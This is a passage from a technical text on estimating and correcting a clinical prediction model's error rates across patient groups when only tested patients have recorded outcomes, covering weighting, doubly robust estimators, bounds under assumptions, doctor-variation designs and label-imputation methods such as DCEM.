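It can also give odd results in small groups. In group B, an unflagged patient with a negative test gets a value of 0.05 + 40 × (0 − 0.05) = −1.95, and so counts as about minus two ill people. Such values usually balance out over many patients, but To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari (2016), in *Nonparametric Estimation of ROC Surfaces Under Verification Bias*, warn that the final estimate can fall below 0 or above 1.

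The auditor should fit both models on one part of the data and apply them to the rest. A flexible illness model can fit the patients it was trained on almost perfectly, which would make Y − m(x) close to zero and remove the correction.

Coston and colleagues used this kind of estimator in their child welfare study, where cases that were not investigated took the place of tested patients. In their simulation, where they knew the model's real performance, the estimator came closest to it. Scoring against recorded outcomes made the worse of two models look better.

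### How little one positive test supports

Group B's corrected sensitivity of 67% depends on one sick person's test result. If that test had been negative, the figure would be 100%, and if one more test had been positive, it would be 50%.

The exact 95% interval for group B's 1 in 20 runs from about 0.1% to 25%. That means between about 1 and 199 of the group's 800 unflagged patients are ill, which puts the model's sensitivity anywhere from 99% down to 29%. For group A, 4 in 80 gives a sensitivity between 45% and 88%. These ranges treat the 80 ill patients among the flagged as known, so they slightly understate the uncertainty. The two groups have the same corrected sensitivity, but the data are consistent with a very large gap in either direction.

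The usual methods for calculating an interval work poorly here. The formula that Arifin and Yusof give for the Begg and Greenes estimate produces an interval of 24% to 110% for group B's sensitivity. The bootstrap, another common method, recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the patients. More than a third of the resamples would contain no positive test among group B's unflagged patients and so give an estimate of 100%.

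In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified disease status in about 10%. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, which is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people who are all verified. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 77% of the time.

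They also found the problem in published work. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases among the women it verified. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart scan study had 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 moved its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only three points. An auditor should therefore report, for each group, how many ill patients doctors found among those the model didn't flag.

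Cronin and Vickers suggest testing a random sample of people with negative results, but note that this exposes some of them to unnecessary procedures. The sample has to be large. If the hospital tested 400 of the 800 unflagged patients in each group and 5% of those tested were positive, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points for each group's sensitivity and about 16 points for the difference between the groups.

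### Which measures go wrong

An auditor who can't correct every measure needs to know which ones to trust. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, distinguish labels that are missing completely at random, missing at random (missingness depends only on recorded features) and missing not at random (missingness depends on the outcome itself). They simulated five scenarios, each with 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model.

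| Patients with a recorded label | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the truth) | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly those who are hard to predict | 63% | 63% | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly those who are easy to predict | 85% | 85% | 0.91 | Correct |
| All healthy patients, half of the ill | 75% | 61% | 0.84 | Risk seems overestimated |
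| All ill patients, half of the healthy | 75% | 86% | 0.84 | Risk seems underestimated |

Calibration measured in tested patients also holds for untested patients if testing depends only on features the model uses, because calibration compares patients who have the same score. If testing depends only on whether patients are ill, sensitivity is still correct, because it is a share of ill patients and losing a random half of them doesn't change that share. Real testing usually depends on both features and illness, so neither measure can be assumed to hold for untested patients. The model in the simulation used every feature that affected who was tested. If doctors decide whom to test using a recorded feature that the model lacks, calibration among tested patients can differ from calibration among untested patients.

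Weighting recovered the true values in all five scenarios, but the researchers had set each patient's chance of having a label. In the last two scenarios, that chance depended on whether the patient was ill. An auditor couldn't estimate that chance, because nobody knows how many untested patients are ill.

### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues propose making part of the selection random, so that the hospital knows each case's chance of getting a label instead of estimating it. They trained three models to predict whether a blood test for haematocrit, troponin or sodium would come back abnormal. When a doctor orders a test whose result the model can predict with near certainty, an alert suggests cancelling it. If doctors comply, the easiest cases go unlabelled, so the model seems to get worse. In simulations on 10,000 Stanford tests of each kind from 2020, the apparent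 AUC fell by up to 20% although the model hadn't changed.

Their solution is to withhold a random share of alerts, such as 5%. The doctor then gets the result as usual, and at 5%, each of these patients counts as 20. They leave out results from doctors who overrode an alert, since those doctors may have had reasons that aren't on record. The weighted AUC matched the true one at every setting, though it became less precise as the hospital withheld fewer alerts.

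This scheme requires no assumption about what doctors knew, which makes it more convincing than any adjustment after the fact. But it measures performance only among patients whose doctor had already ordered the test. For a model whose alerts prompt tests, the equivalent is to test some unflagged patients at random. The researchers simulated the scheme on past data, so they didn't show how doctors would respond to it.

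### Estimating errors at a new hospital

A hospital that is considering a model usually has outcomes only from somewhere else, and only for patients whom doctors there chose to test. Ulichney and Coston extend the doubly robust approach to this situation. Their estimator relies on four assumptions:

- At the original hospital, testing is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded features.
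- Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the original hospital had some chance of a test.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the original one.

Let L be the model's error for one patient, such as the gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, and let μ(x) be the average error for features x, estimated from tested patients. The average error at the new hospital is then

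(1/n) × [Σ μ(x) over its n patients + Σ w(x) × (L − μ(x)) over tested patients at the original hospital].

The weight w(x) is the number of patients with features x at the new hospital divided by the number of tested patients with those features at the original one. If the new hospital has 300 such patients and the original tested 20, each of the 20 counts as 15.

The researchers tried this on a database of more than 200,000 US intensive care admissions. They trained a model on 1,095 patients at one hospital and used another 730 from the same hospital to estimate the model's error at three hospitals with different mixes of age and ethnicity. The features were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes and the testing so they would know the true error. Older patients were at higher risk and increasingly likely to have no label, while the overall share with labels stayed near 30%.

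The study compared the estimates with the true error among 1,829, 2,120 and 1,049 patients at the three hospitals. Its estimator was the least biased at all three. Its total error, which includes both bias and random variation, was among the lowest. At two of the hospitals, however, a method that corrected only for who was tested or only for differences in patients had about the same total error.

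They also used real lab results, such as raised troponin within 24 hours of admission. For low blood oxygen at one hospital and a marker of heart strain at two, correcting for testing alone gave a much lower error estimate than correcting for both problems. Nobody knows the untested patients' results, so these comparisons show that the choice of method affects the estimate, but not which method is right.

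In further simulations, they broke one assumption at a time. When an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and the outcome, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened when patients with the same features had different risks at the two hospitals. Their estimator held up better when one kind of patient was never tested at the original hospital. This is only limited reassurance, because plain weighting also stayed unbiased despite having no information about such patients, so the new population probably contained few of them.

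### Error rates for each group

Corbin and colleagues estimated performance across all patients, not for separate demographic groups. Ulichney and Coston did the same, but they suggest applying their method to subgroups. An auditor can do this by restricting the sums to one group at a time.

Estimating the false negative rate at a new hospital takes one more step because the rate is a ratio. The auditor first estimates the share of the group that is ill and missed by the model, setting L to 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else. The auditor then estimates the share that is ill, setting L to 1 for every ill patient and 0 for everyone else, and divides the first share by the second. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) derives a similar doubly robust formula for sensitivity in a new population, and *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness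 in risk prediction* (2022) derives estimators for groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as race and gender.

The testing model has to allow for doctors testing the groups at different rates. In the example, doctors tested 100 of the 1,600 unflagged patients across both groups, so a model that ignored group would give each of those 100 a weight of 16. The auditor would then estimate 64 missed patients in group A and 16 in group B. Estimated sensitivity would be 56% in A and 83% in B, a gap of 28 points that doesn't exist. The model needs a separate effect of the flag for each group, not just a term for group, because doctors tested flagged patients at the same rate in both groups and unflagged patients at different rates.

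The auditor can catch this mistake by checking that, within each group, the tested patients' weights add up to roughly the number of patients they are meant to represent. With a weight of 16, group A's 80 tested patients stand for 1,280 unflagged people instead of 800, and group B's 20 stand for only 320. The auditor can repeat the check by age, main complaint and triage score, and should refit the testing model if the totals are far off. The weights can pass this check on every recorded feature and still be wrong if doctors chose whom to test based on something they didn't record.

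## Estimating errors when testing depended on things not in the record

Weighting fails when doctors decide whom to test using signs they never record. It assigns two patients with identical records the same estimated chance of being tested, even if one was grey and sweating and the other seemed comfortable. If only the first was tested, weighting uses that result in place of the second patient's missing one, although the first patient was much more likely to be ill.

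In group B of the previous section's example, doctors tested 20 of the 800 unflagged patients and found one ill. Weighting counts that patient as 40. But if the 20 were the patients who looked worst, the other 780 are probably healthier than their records suggest. If 1% of them are ill, the model missed about 9 ill patients instead of 40, and its sensitivity is 90% instead of 67%. Weighting can also overestimate sensitivity. If doctors misread this group's symptoms and tested 20 of the healthier patients, 10% of the rest might be ill, and sensitivity would be 50%.

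Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, express the problem as one unknown quantity. For patients with recorded features x, it is the difference in risk between the untested and the tested:

δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | x, T = 0) − P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1).

Let δ(x) be the risk among untested patients (T = 0) with recorded features x, minus the risk among tested patients (T = 1) with the same features. The true risk is then P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1) + P(T = 0 | x) × δ(x). Selection on observables means δ(x) is zero, but test results alone can't show whether it is, because δ(x) depends on the outcomes of untested patients. A given nonzero δ(x) causes a larger error where testing is rarer, because the formula multiplies it by the share untested.

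A model can greatly overestimate untested patients' risk when it lacks information that doctors had. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model on the results of heart attack tests at a large US hospital. Its predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would produce 2,738 positive results, while doctors had found 266 in the same sample. The researchers considered the larger number implausible. When they added electrocardiograms, which doctors had seen but the model had not included, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had one.

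### Comparing doctors who test more with doctors who test less

One doctor might test a patient whom another would leave untested. If patients are assigned to doctors at random, different doctors' patients are alike on average, even in ways that nobody records. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this idea in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing missing outcomes.

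In the bail setting, with invented numbers, contraction works as follows:

1. Find the most lenient judge, who released 900 of 1,000 defendants.
2. Rank those 900 by the model's predicted risk.
3. To imitate a release rate of 80%, remove the 100 riskiest, which leaves 800.
4. Count how many of the 800 failed to return to court. If 72 did, the failure rate is 72 out of 1,000, or 7.2%.
5. Compare this with the failure rate of judges who released 80% of their own defendants.

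Every outcome in step 4 was observed, because the lenient judge released all 800 people. But the method can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, and it uses only one judge's cases, so the result is imprecise if that judge heard few. It also assumes that the model would detain the same 100 people as the lenient judge, but the model might have rated some of them low-risk. Rambachan and colleagues point out that contraction therefore returns just one of the failure rates consistent with the data.

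For a medical test, the auditor starts with the doctor who tests the most patients. Suppose this doctor tests 300 of 1,000 patients and finds 60 ill, 45 of them among the 100 tested patients with the highest scores. Other doctors, who test 100 of every 1,000 patients, find 35 ill. Since the doctors' patients are alike on average, each 1,000 should include the same number of ill people, so testing 100 by score would miss 10 fewer than these other doctors do. Contraction can't provide a false negative rate because nobody knows how many patients are ill in total.

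The model's measured performance is also partly due to what the high-testing doctor noticed, because the model ranks only patients whom that doctor chose to test. If the doctor overlooks heart attacks in women, those women aren't among the 300, so the model can't rank them. An auditor who runs the comparison separately for men and women should also choose the high-testing doctor separately for each group, since the doctor who tests the most men may not test the most women.

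### What the extra tests find

Differences in how often doctors test can also help estimate how many ill patients the model misses. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 unflagged patients from the same group. One tests 100 and finds 20 ill, and the other tests 300 and finds 40 ill. The 200 extra tests found 20 more ill patients, a rate of 10%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when this 10% is the risk for everyone. If Z is the doctor, the formula is

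P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(T × Y, Z | x) / Cov(T, Z | x),

which here is 20/200. It requires three conditions about the doctors:

- Some doctors test more than others.
- Which doctor a patient sees is unrelated to how ill the patient is.
- The doctor affects whether a result exists but not what it is.

The formula also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, the doctor's effect on a patient's chance of being tested is unrelated to the patient's risk. The researchers call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. In the example, 20% of the first doctor's tests were positive, but only 10% of the second doctor's extra tests were, which suggests that doctors test the most worrying patients first. If so, the 700 patients whom even the second doctor did not test probably have a risk below 10%.

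Without that last assumption, the data show only that between 40 and 740 of the second doctor's patients are ill, a risk of between 4% and 74%. If the second doctor would test everyone the first would, and the remaining 700 are no more likely to be ill than the extra 200, the upper limit falls to 11%. Both conditions can fail. Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely that one decision-maker would select everyone whom a stricter one would. The second condition can fail in a group whose symptoms doctors misread, because the sickest patients may not be tested first.

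Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal to fill in a missing outcome as negative when several decision-makers consistently decide against a case. This would be risky in a fairness audit because, if all the doctors at a hospital overlook the same symptoms in the same group, patients in that group who have the condition would be labeled negative.

### Heart attack tests on different shifts

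Mullainathan and Obermeyer combined this kind of variation with evidence on what later happened to patients. They studied 246,265 emergency visits from 2010 to 2015, after excluding people aged 80 or over and those already in very poor health. In 2.9% of visits, the patient had a stress test or a catheterisation within ten days. Of those tested, 14.6% later got a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

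They trained a model to predict that result from 16,405 features available at the start of the visit, then looked for testing mistakes among patients held out of training. Over-testing was the easier mistake to find, because tested patients have results. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at about $90,000 per year of life saved, but 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

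To find under-testing, the researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a blocked artery that a blood test confirmed among untested patients over the next 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the highest-risk of ten bins and 6.8% in the next. The researchers had set the cutoffs so that each bin held a tenth of the tested patients, who were at higher risk than untested patients. The highest bin therefore contained only 0.15% of untested patients, or roughly 100 visits, and an auditor who split it by race would have very few events to compare.

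High event rates among untested patients don't prove that doctors made a mistake, because the doctors may have recognised the danger and judged the patients too frail for treatment. But doctors who suspect a heart problem order an electrocardiogram even for frail patients. The researchers sorted patients into four bins by risk, and in the highest-risk bin, 4.3% of the untested patients who didn't get an electrocardiogram had an event. Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients.

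The shift comparison provides more direct evidence. The hospital's triage staff change during the day, and some teams' patients get more tests than others'. For each visit, the researchers calculated the testing rate among all other patients on the same shift. They compared patients with similar predicted risk, adjusting for the hour, day of the week, week and year of arrival. Age, sex, race, income and heart risk factors didn't differ significantly between high-testing and low-testing shifts. Predicted risk was very slightly higher on high-testing shifts.

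On average, arriving on a high-testing shift had no significant effect on health over the following year. But in the highest-risk of five bins, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of about a third. This bin held far fewer than a fifth of all patients, because its cutoff was also based on the tested patients.

This is good evidence that doctors did not test some patients who needed it, but the size of the effect is harder to believe. On Monday evenings, for example, high-risk patients had a 19.9% chance of a test on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If three more tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, about four in five of the extra tests would have saved a life. The result is more plausible under another of the researchers' estimates, in which testing rates were 32% on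 the top quarter of shifts and 18% on average. Teams that test more may also take better care of high-risk patients in other ways. The researchers argue that better care would have helped low-risk patients too, but few of them die, so the benefit would be hard to see.

The researchers estimate that the additional tests needed would equal between 15.6% and 99.5% of the tests doctors already do. The low figure counts only patients in the highest-risk of the five bins, and the high one assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk. The researchers also found over-testing and under-testing in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, although those data had no shift times.

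An auditor could repeat the shift comparison within each demographic group, but would need a very large hospital. A typical difference between shifts (one standard deviation) changed a patient's chance of a test by only 0.19 percentage points. In a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the margin of error would be about three times as wide as for the whole hospital. The method also provides no information about patients whom no shift would test.

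### Later events and linked records

Even without variation in testing, an auditor can check what later happened to untested patients. Schubert and colleagues did this for their electrocardiogram models. An unflagged patient who has a heart attack the following week was probably a missed case.

The most obvious problem is that later events go missing from the record too. In the heart attack study, the researchers linked the hospital's records to a national death index, so they could see deaths anywhere in the country, but they could see other events only if the patient returned to the same health system. Suppose that in each group, 30% of missed heart attacks lead to another event within a month, and that 90% of those patients return to the same health system in group A but only 60% in group B. The record then shows an event for 27% of the misses in A and 18% in B, so the model appears to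 miss fewer ill patients in B.

Deaths are recorded more completely but are a less specific sign of missed heart attacks. If one group has more cancer or kidney disease, more of its untested patients will die even if doctors missed no heart attacks.

Linking health records to a disease registry, such as a cancer registry, adds diagnoses from other hospitals. It doesn't add disease that no doctor has found, so the labels still reflect unequal access to diagnosis. Matching by name and date of birth can also fail more often for people who have moved or changed their name. An auditor should report the share of patients matched in each group.

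Rambachan and colleagues show how to use a later event, even if it is an imperfect sign of illness, to estimate a range for the share of untested patients who are ill. They assume that the event agrees with the true outcome equally often in tested and untested patients with the same features. Suppose that the presence or absence of an event matches the test result in 90% of tested patients, and that 4% of untested patients have an event. Under this assumption, the event is wrong for 10% of untested patients, so between 6% (10% − 4%) and 14% (10% + 4%) of them are ill. The assumption is doubtful for heart attacks, because a stent may prevent a later event in tested patients who are ill, while untested patients got no stent.

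### Reading charts and testing at random

A hospital can also ask clinicians to judge from charts whether untested patients were ill. It should choose the charts at random within each group and hide the model's score from the reviewers, who might otherwise agree with it. If two reviewers each read all 400 charts in a sample and spend 15 minutes per chart, the work takes 200 hours in total.

Chart reviewers can read only what the first doctor recorded. If that doctor didn't ask a woman about jaw pain, her chart won't mention it, and the reviewers will probably miss what the doctor missed. Chart review therefore brings back label bias in the groups whose symptoms doctors overlook. It works better when the chart contains evidence that nobody acted on, such as an abnormal electrocardiogram.

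Experts' judgements are harder to check when treatment hides the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after a cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It notes that these decisions can depend on unrecorded signs at the bedside and on the same predictions about recovery that the model is supposed to help with. Standard corrections are therefore hard to justify. Experts can estimate what would have happened, but a model whose predictions match their estimates may only have learned the profession's beliefs.

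Testing a random sample of untested patients is the most convincing option, because chance rather than a doctor decides who is tested. Suppose the hospital tests 200 of group B's 780 untested, unflagged patients and finds that six (3%) are ill, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%. If 80 of the flagged patients are ill, the model's sensitivity is about 77%, with a range of 61% to 89% based on that interval.

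A hospital can offer a blood test to people who feel well, but it can't ethically give them an invasive test such as cardiac catheterization. Using a less invasive test instead changes the label, so the auditor has to check what that test misses in each group.

When patients refuse testing, the labels become selective again. If 50 of the 200 patients decline and the hospital finds that five of the other 150 are ill, between 2.5% and 27.5% of the 200 could be ill. Refusal rates may also differ between groups if one has more reason to distrust the hospital.

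### What the data show with no assumptions

Often none of this evidence is available, and the auditor has only the original test results. It is still possible to calculate the highest and lowest sensitivity consistent with them. In group B, the results are:

| | Tested and positive | Tested and negative | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 19 | 780 |

Sensitivity is lowest, at 40/(40 + 781) or 5%, if every untested patient the model flagged is healthy and every untested patient it didn't flag is ill. It is highest, at 140/(140 + 1) or 99%, if the reverse is true. Group A's range is 5% to 97%, so the data alone barely constrain either group's sensitivity or the gap between them.

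Medical knowledge can rule out extremes such as all 780 patients being ill. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) does this partly by assuming that the overall rate of disease is known. The paper studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large research database. About 51% had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those who had one were diagnosed with breast cancer. Published statistics suggested a rate of 2% among all the women, which implies a rate of about 1% among those without a mammogram.

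They also assume that some features, such as height, affect testing only through a patient's risk of disease. They don't assume this for race or income, because access to care is unequal. Their model can therefore still detect unequal testing.

Rambachan and colleagues instead limit how much an untested patient's risk can differ from that of tested patients with the same record. The auditor chooses the lowest and highest multiple of the tested patients' risk that an untested patient's risk can be. With multiples of 0.5 and 2, between 20% and 80% of group B's untested flagged patients are ill, as are between 2.5% and 10% of its untested unflagged patients. Sensitivity is lowest when 20% of the untested flagged patients and 10% of the untested unflagged patients are ill, which gives 60/(60 + 79), or 43%.

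| Assumption about group B | Possible sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 5% to 99% |
| 120 of the 1,000 patients are ill | 33% to 99% |
| Untested patients have 0.5 to 2 times the risk of tested ones | 43% to 85% |
| Both of the above | 50% to 83% |
| Untested patients have 0.5 to 1 times the risk | 60% to 80% |
| Untested patients have the same risk | 67% |

A wrong assumption can produce a narrow but wrong range. Suppose 120 patients are ill, but the auditor estimates 90 by taking the disease rate from statistics that count only diagnosed cases. Combined with multipliers of 0.5 and 2, this estimate gives a sensitivity range of 67% to 77%, although the true sensitivity could be as low as 50%. Official statistics are most likely to miss cases in undertested groups.

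To choose sensible multipliers, an auditor can set aside a recorded variable, such as the triage score, and find tested and untested patients who are similar on the rest of the record. The auditor then uses the full record to estimate each group's risk. If the untested patients have 0.7 times the risk of the tested ones, choosing a multiplier of 0.5 means assuming that doctors' unrecorded observations matter more than the triage score. Clinicians can judge whether that is plausible.

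### Comparing ranges between groups

Suppose the auditor chooses multipliers of 0.5 to 1, because doctors probably test people who look ill. Sensitivity is then 60% to 78% in group A and 60% to 80% in group B. If the multipliers can differ between groups, the true gap could be as large as 18 points in A's favour or 20 in B's. Using the same multiplier for both groups limits the gap to 2 points.

The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether doctors' unrecorded judgement works equally well for both groups. An auditor shouldn't assume that it does, because unequal judgement is one of the main reasons to do the audit. If group A's multiplier is 1, the model's sensitivity would be 10 points lower for group B than for group A if group B's untested unflagged patients had only 1.5 times the risk of its tested ones (7.5% instead of 5%).

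An auditor who has found a gap can ask how wrong the assumptions would have to be to remove it. Suppose the corrected sensitivity was 80% in group A and 67% in group B. The gap would disappear if B's untested unflagged patients had about half the risk of the tested ones. Rambachan and colleagues call the point where the gap disappears the breakdown level. They calculated one for personal loans at an Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The problem has the same form there, because nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan they never took out, but the bank's results don't show how large the multipliers are in medicine.

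### Showing that a better model exists

An auditor can sometimes show that a model should be replaced without knowing how many patients it misses. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another model could make fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap between how often it flags each group. If none could, the current model is on what they call the fairness-accuracy frontier.

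One method makes no assumption about who was tested. It favors the current model by treating all its predictions for untested patients as correct, so that flagged patients count as ill and unflagged ones as healthy. If another model still does better in both groups, then some model provably beats the current one whatever the missing outcomes are.

For example, suppose two groups of equal size each have 100 flagged patients with identical records. In each group, doctors tested 70 of these patients and found 60 healthy. The current model is wrong about at least 60 of the 100. A model that didn't flag them would be wrong about at most 40 (the 10 found ill and the 30 untested), and the gap in flagging rates between the groups would stay the same.

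Changing the prediction for patients with a given record is certain to reduce errors only if more than half of all those patients had a test result that contradicts the current model. In group B, only 60 of the 200 flagged patients had a negative test, so the method can't rule out the current model. Because more than half of the patients must be tested, the method might work for a routine blood count, which more than half of emergency patients get, but not for a test that doctors order at 3% of visits.

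The method also counts all errors equally, like the overall accuracy figures that Matos and colleagues advise against. Liu and colleagues haven't yet applied the method to real data.

### When to report a range and when to say that the data can't answer

An auditor should report a range if every value in it would lead the hospital to the same decision. Suppose a hospital requires a model to detect at least half of the ill patients in every group. A range of 60% to 80% meets that requirement, provided the hospital accepts the multipliers used to calculate it. The auditor should choose those multipliers before seeing the results and explain them in clinical terms, for example by saying that untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested patients with the same record.

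The range also has to allow for chance. The range of 60% to 80% for group B was calculated as if the 5% positive rate, from one positive result in 20 tests, were exact. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.1% to 25%, which widens the range to 24% to 98%. The hospital could no longer be confident that the model passes.

I would not report a best estimate of the gap between groups A and B, even though the corrected sensitivity is 67% in both. The auditors should say that they can't tell whether the model misses more ill patients in group B, and recommend testing a random sample of unflagged patients in both groups.

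## Correcting the model

When an audit finds that a model misses more of the ill patients in one group than in another, the best remedy is usually a better label, as with the care-management score. Developers can also narrow the target to the kind of disease the model's inputs can show. If neither is possible, they have to correct the model while keeping a label they know is faulty.

Corrections differ mainly in how much they rely on the recorded outcomes. Some treat an untested patient's outcome as unknown and infer it. Others keep the recorded label but change the inputs so that the model reproduces fewer of the label's errors. The best-known methods treat the recorded outcomes as correct and adjust the model until its error rates match across patient groups.

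Researchers cannot check a correction for selective labels against outcomes that were never recorded. Most therefore test it on simulated patients, or on real patients with nearly complete outcomes, after hiding some of those outcomes. These tests show that a method works when its assumptions hold. The best evidence on whether those assumptions hold in a hospital is what later happened to patients whom doctors did not test, but few studies have this evidence.

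### Inferring results from similar tested patients

In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens propose Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). It adapts a standard way of fitting a model to incomplete data, which alternates between guessing the missing values and refitting the model:

1. Train a model on tested patients to predict illness.
2. Train another model on all patients to predict who gets a test, using their features and their group.
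3. Label each tested patient with the actual result. Label each untested patient with the illness model's current estimate, such as 0.2 for a 20% risk.
4. Retrain the illness model on everyone, using these labels and a penalty that depends on the chance of a test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

Let ŷ be a patient's predicted risk, t̂ the estimated chance of a test, Q the label from step 3 and Ỹ the label on record, which is zero for untested patients. In step 4, each patient adds

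L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(Ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

to the total that the software minimises. L is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that grows as the prediction moves away from the label.

The added penalty lowers the predicted risk for an untested patient, and lowers it more if the patient was likely to be tested. If step 3 gives two untested patients a risk of 20%, the formula alone would put the prediction at 17% for one who had a 90% chance of a test and 19.7% for one who had a 10% chance. The penalty therefore reduces the risk attached to a feature less if the feature is common in an undertested group than if it is common in a well-tested one. Under the method's assumptions, the lack of a test gives no further information about a patient's health once the features are known, so the penalty offsets unequal testing and is not an inference about the patient.

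DCEM assumes that the record explains who got a test, and that a patient's group affects testing but not illness among patients with the same features. It can't learn about patients whom doctors never test. Its scores also need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities, because the formula counts ill patients with a positive test twice. If doctors tested everyone with a given set of features and 20% were ill, the method would predict 33%. The researchers judged it on rankings, which the double counting doesn't affect.

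The main simulation used 20,000 simulated patients for training and 20,000 for evaluation, and was repeated with differently shaped relationships between features and illness. Doctors tested a quarter of patients. One group had half the disease rate of the other but was twice as likely to be tested, so the sicker group was undertested. The typical AUC was 0.787 for DCEM, 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients, and 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as negative during training.

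DCEM's advantage over training on tested patients was in the worst case, where its AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.623. The researchers also measured the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which is zero if both groups get the same trade-off between sensitivity and false positive rate. The largest area was 0.060 for DCEM and 0.083 for training on tested patients. DCEM did not clearly outperform the other methods when doctors undertested the healthier group instead, and no method did well when doctors tested very few patients.

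The researchers tested DCEM on real data from 5,301 Black and White patients in an intensive care database. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the sepsis labels as true. To hide some of the labels, they simulated doctors who chose whom to test based on the components of qSOFA, a bedside score for suspected sepsis. In the setting they report in most detail, DCEM had an AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels and 0.593 for the next best method.

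The gap between the groups' curves was 0.105 for DCEM, and three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps. DCEM recovered most of the accuracy lost to hidden labels, but there was little to recover because even the model trained on every label ranked patients poorly. The simulation also left out the unrecorded signs that real doctors act on.

### Adding a known disease rate

Balachandar and colleagues allow for those unrecorded signs. Their model gives each patient a risk score r = Xβ + Z, where X is the recorded features, β their weights and Z everything that affects risk but isn't on record. The probabilities of illness and of a test are

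P(Y = 1) = s(r) and P(T = 1) = s(αr + Xδ),

where s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter α sets how steeply testing rises with risk. The weights δ capture whatever else affects testing, so a negative δ for a group means that its members get fewer tests than others at the same risk.

Many combinations of these parameters fit the same data. Doctors may be very good at spotting hidden illness and the untested may be healthy, or doctors may test almost at random and the untested may be as ill as the tested. Two constraints from the earlier section on unrecorded signs narrow the possibilities. The first is a known overall disease rate. The second is a list of features, such as height, that affect testing only through risk, and it sets δ to zero for those features. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise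 and more accurate.

Unlike most of this literature, the UK Biobank study also has later outcomes for people who actually went untested. Some women who had no mammogram during the ten-year study came back for a later visit. Among them, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk were diagnosed with breast cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and about what established breast cancer models achieve with similar information.

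The researchers also withheld each woman's family history of breast cancer from the model, to test whether its estimate of Z was correlated with it. Among the fifth of women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth.

Without the known disease rate, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and later falls, which contradicts decades of evidence. British women don't get routine mammograms before 50, so the younger women who had one were unusually likely to have cancer, and the model generalized from them to all women their age.

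This is the most convincing test of any correction here, but it doesn't test fairness. The estimates of δ were negative for Black and Asian women, which would mean undertesting, but both groups were small and the intervals included zero. The study doesn't report errors by race among untested women. Women who return for a research visit may also differ from those who don't.

### Trusting doctors who agree

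Neither method provides much information about patients whom doctors almost never test. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using the doctors' own judgement for these patients. The developer trains a model to predict the doctors' decisions, finds the cases with less than, say, a 5% chance of a test, and adds them to the training data as negatives. Weighting can then correct for the remaining uneven testing. The method assumes that when experts nearly all decide against a test, they are right.

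One correction is to add cases that experts confidently dismissed to the training data as negatives. It was tested on data from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, using the first call about each of 47,305 children to predict whether social workers would later remove the child from home. The first test used partly simulated labels, which made the call workers' confident decisions correct by design. A model trained only on investigated calls gave badly wrong scores to calls that workers had confidently dismissed, and adding those calls as negatives fixed this. With the real labels, adding them made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few dismissals were predictable enough to be added. The real data can't show whether the workers were right, because nobody knows what happened to the dismissed children.

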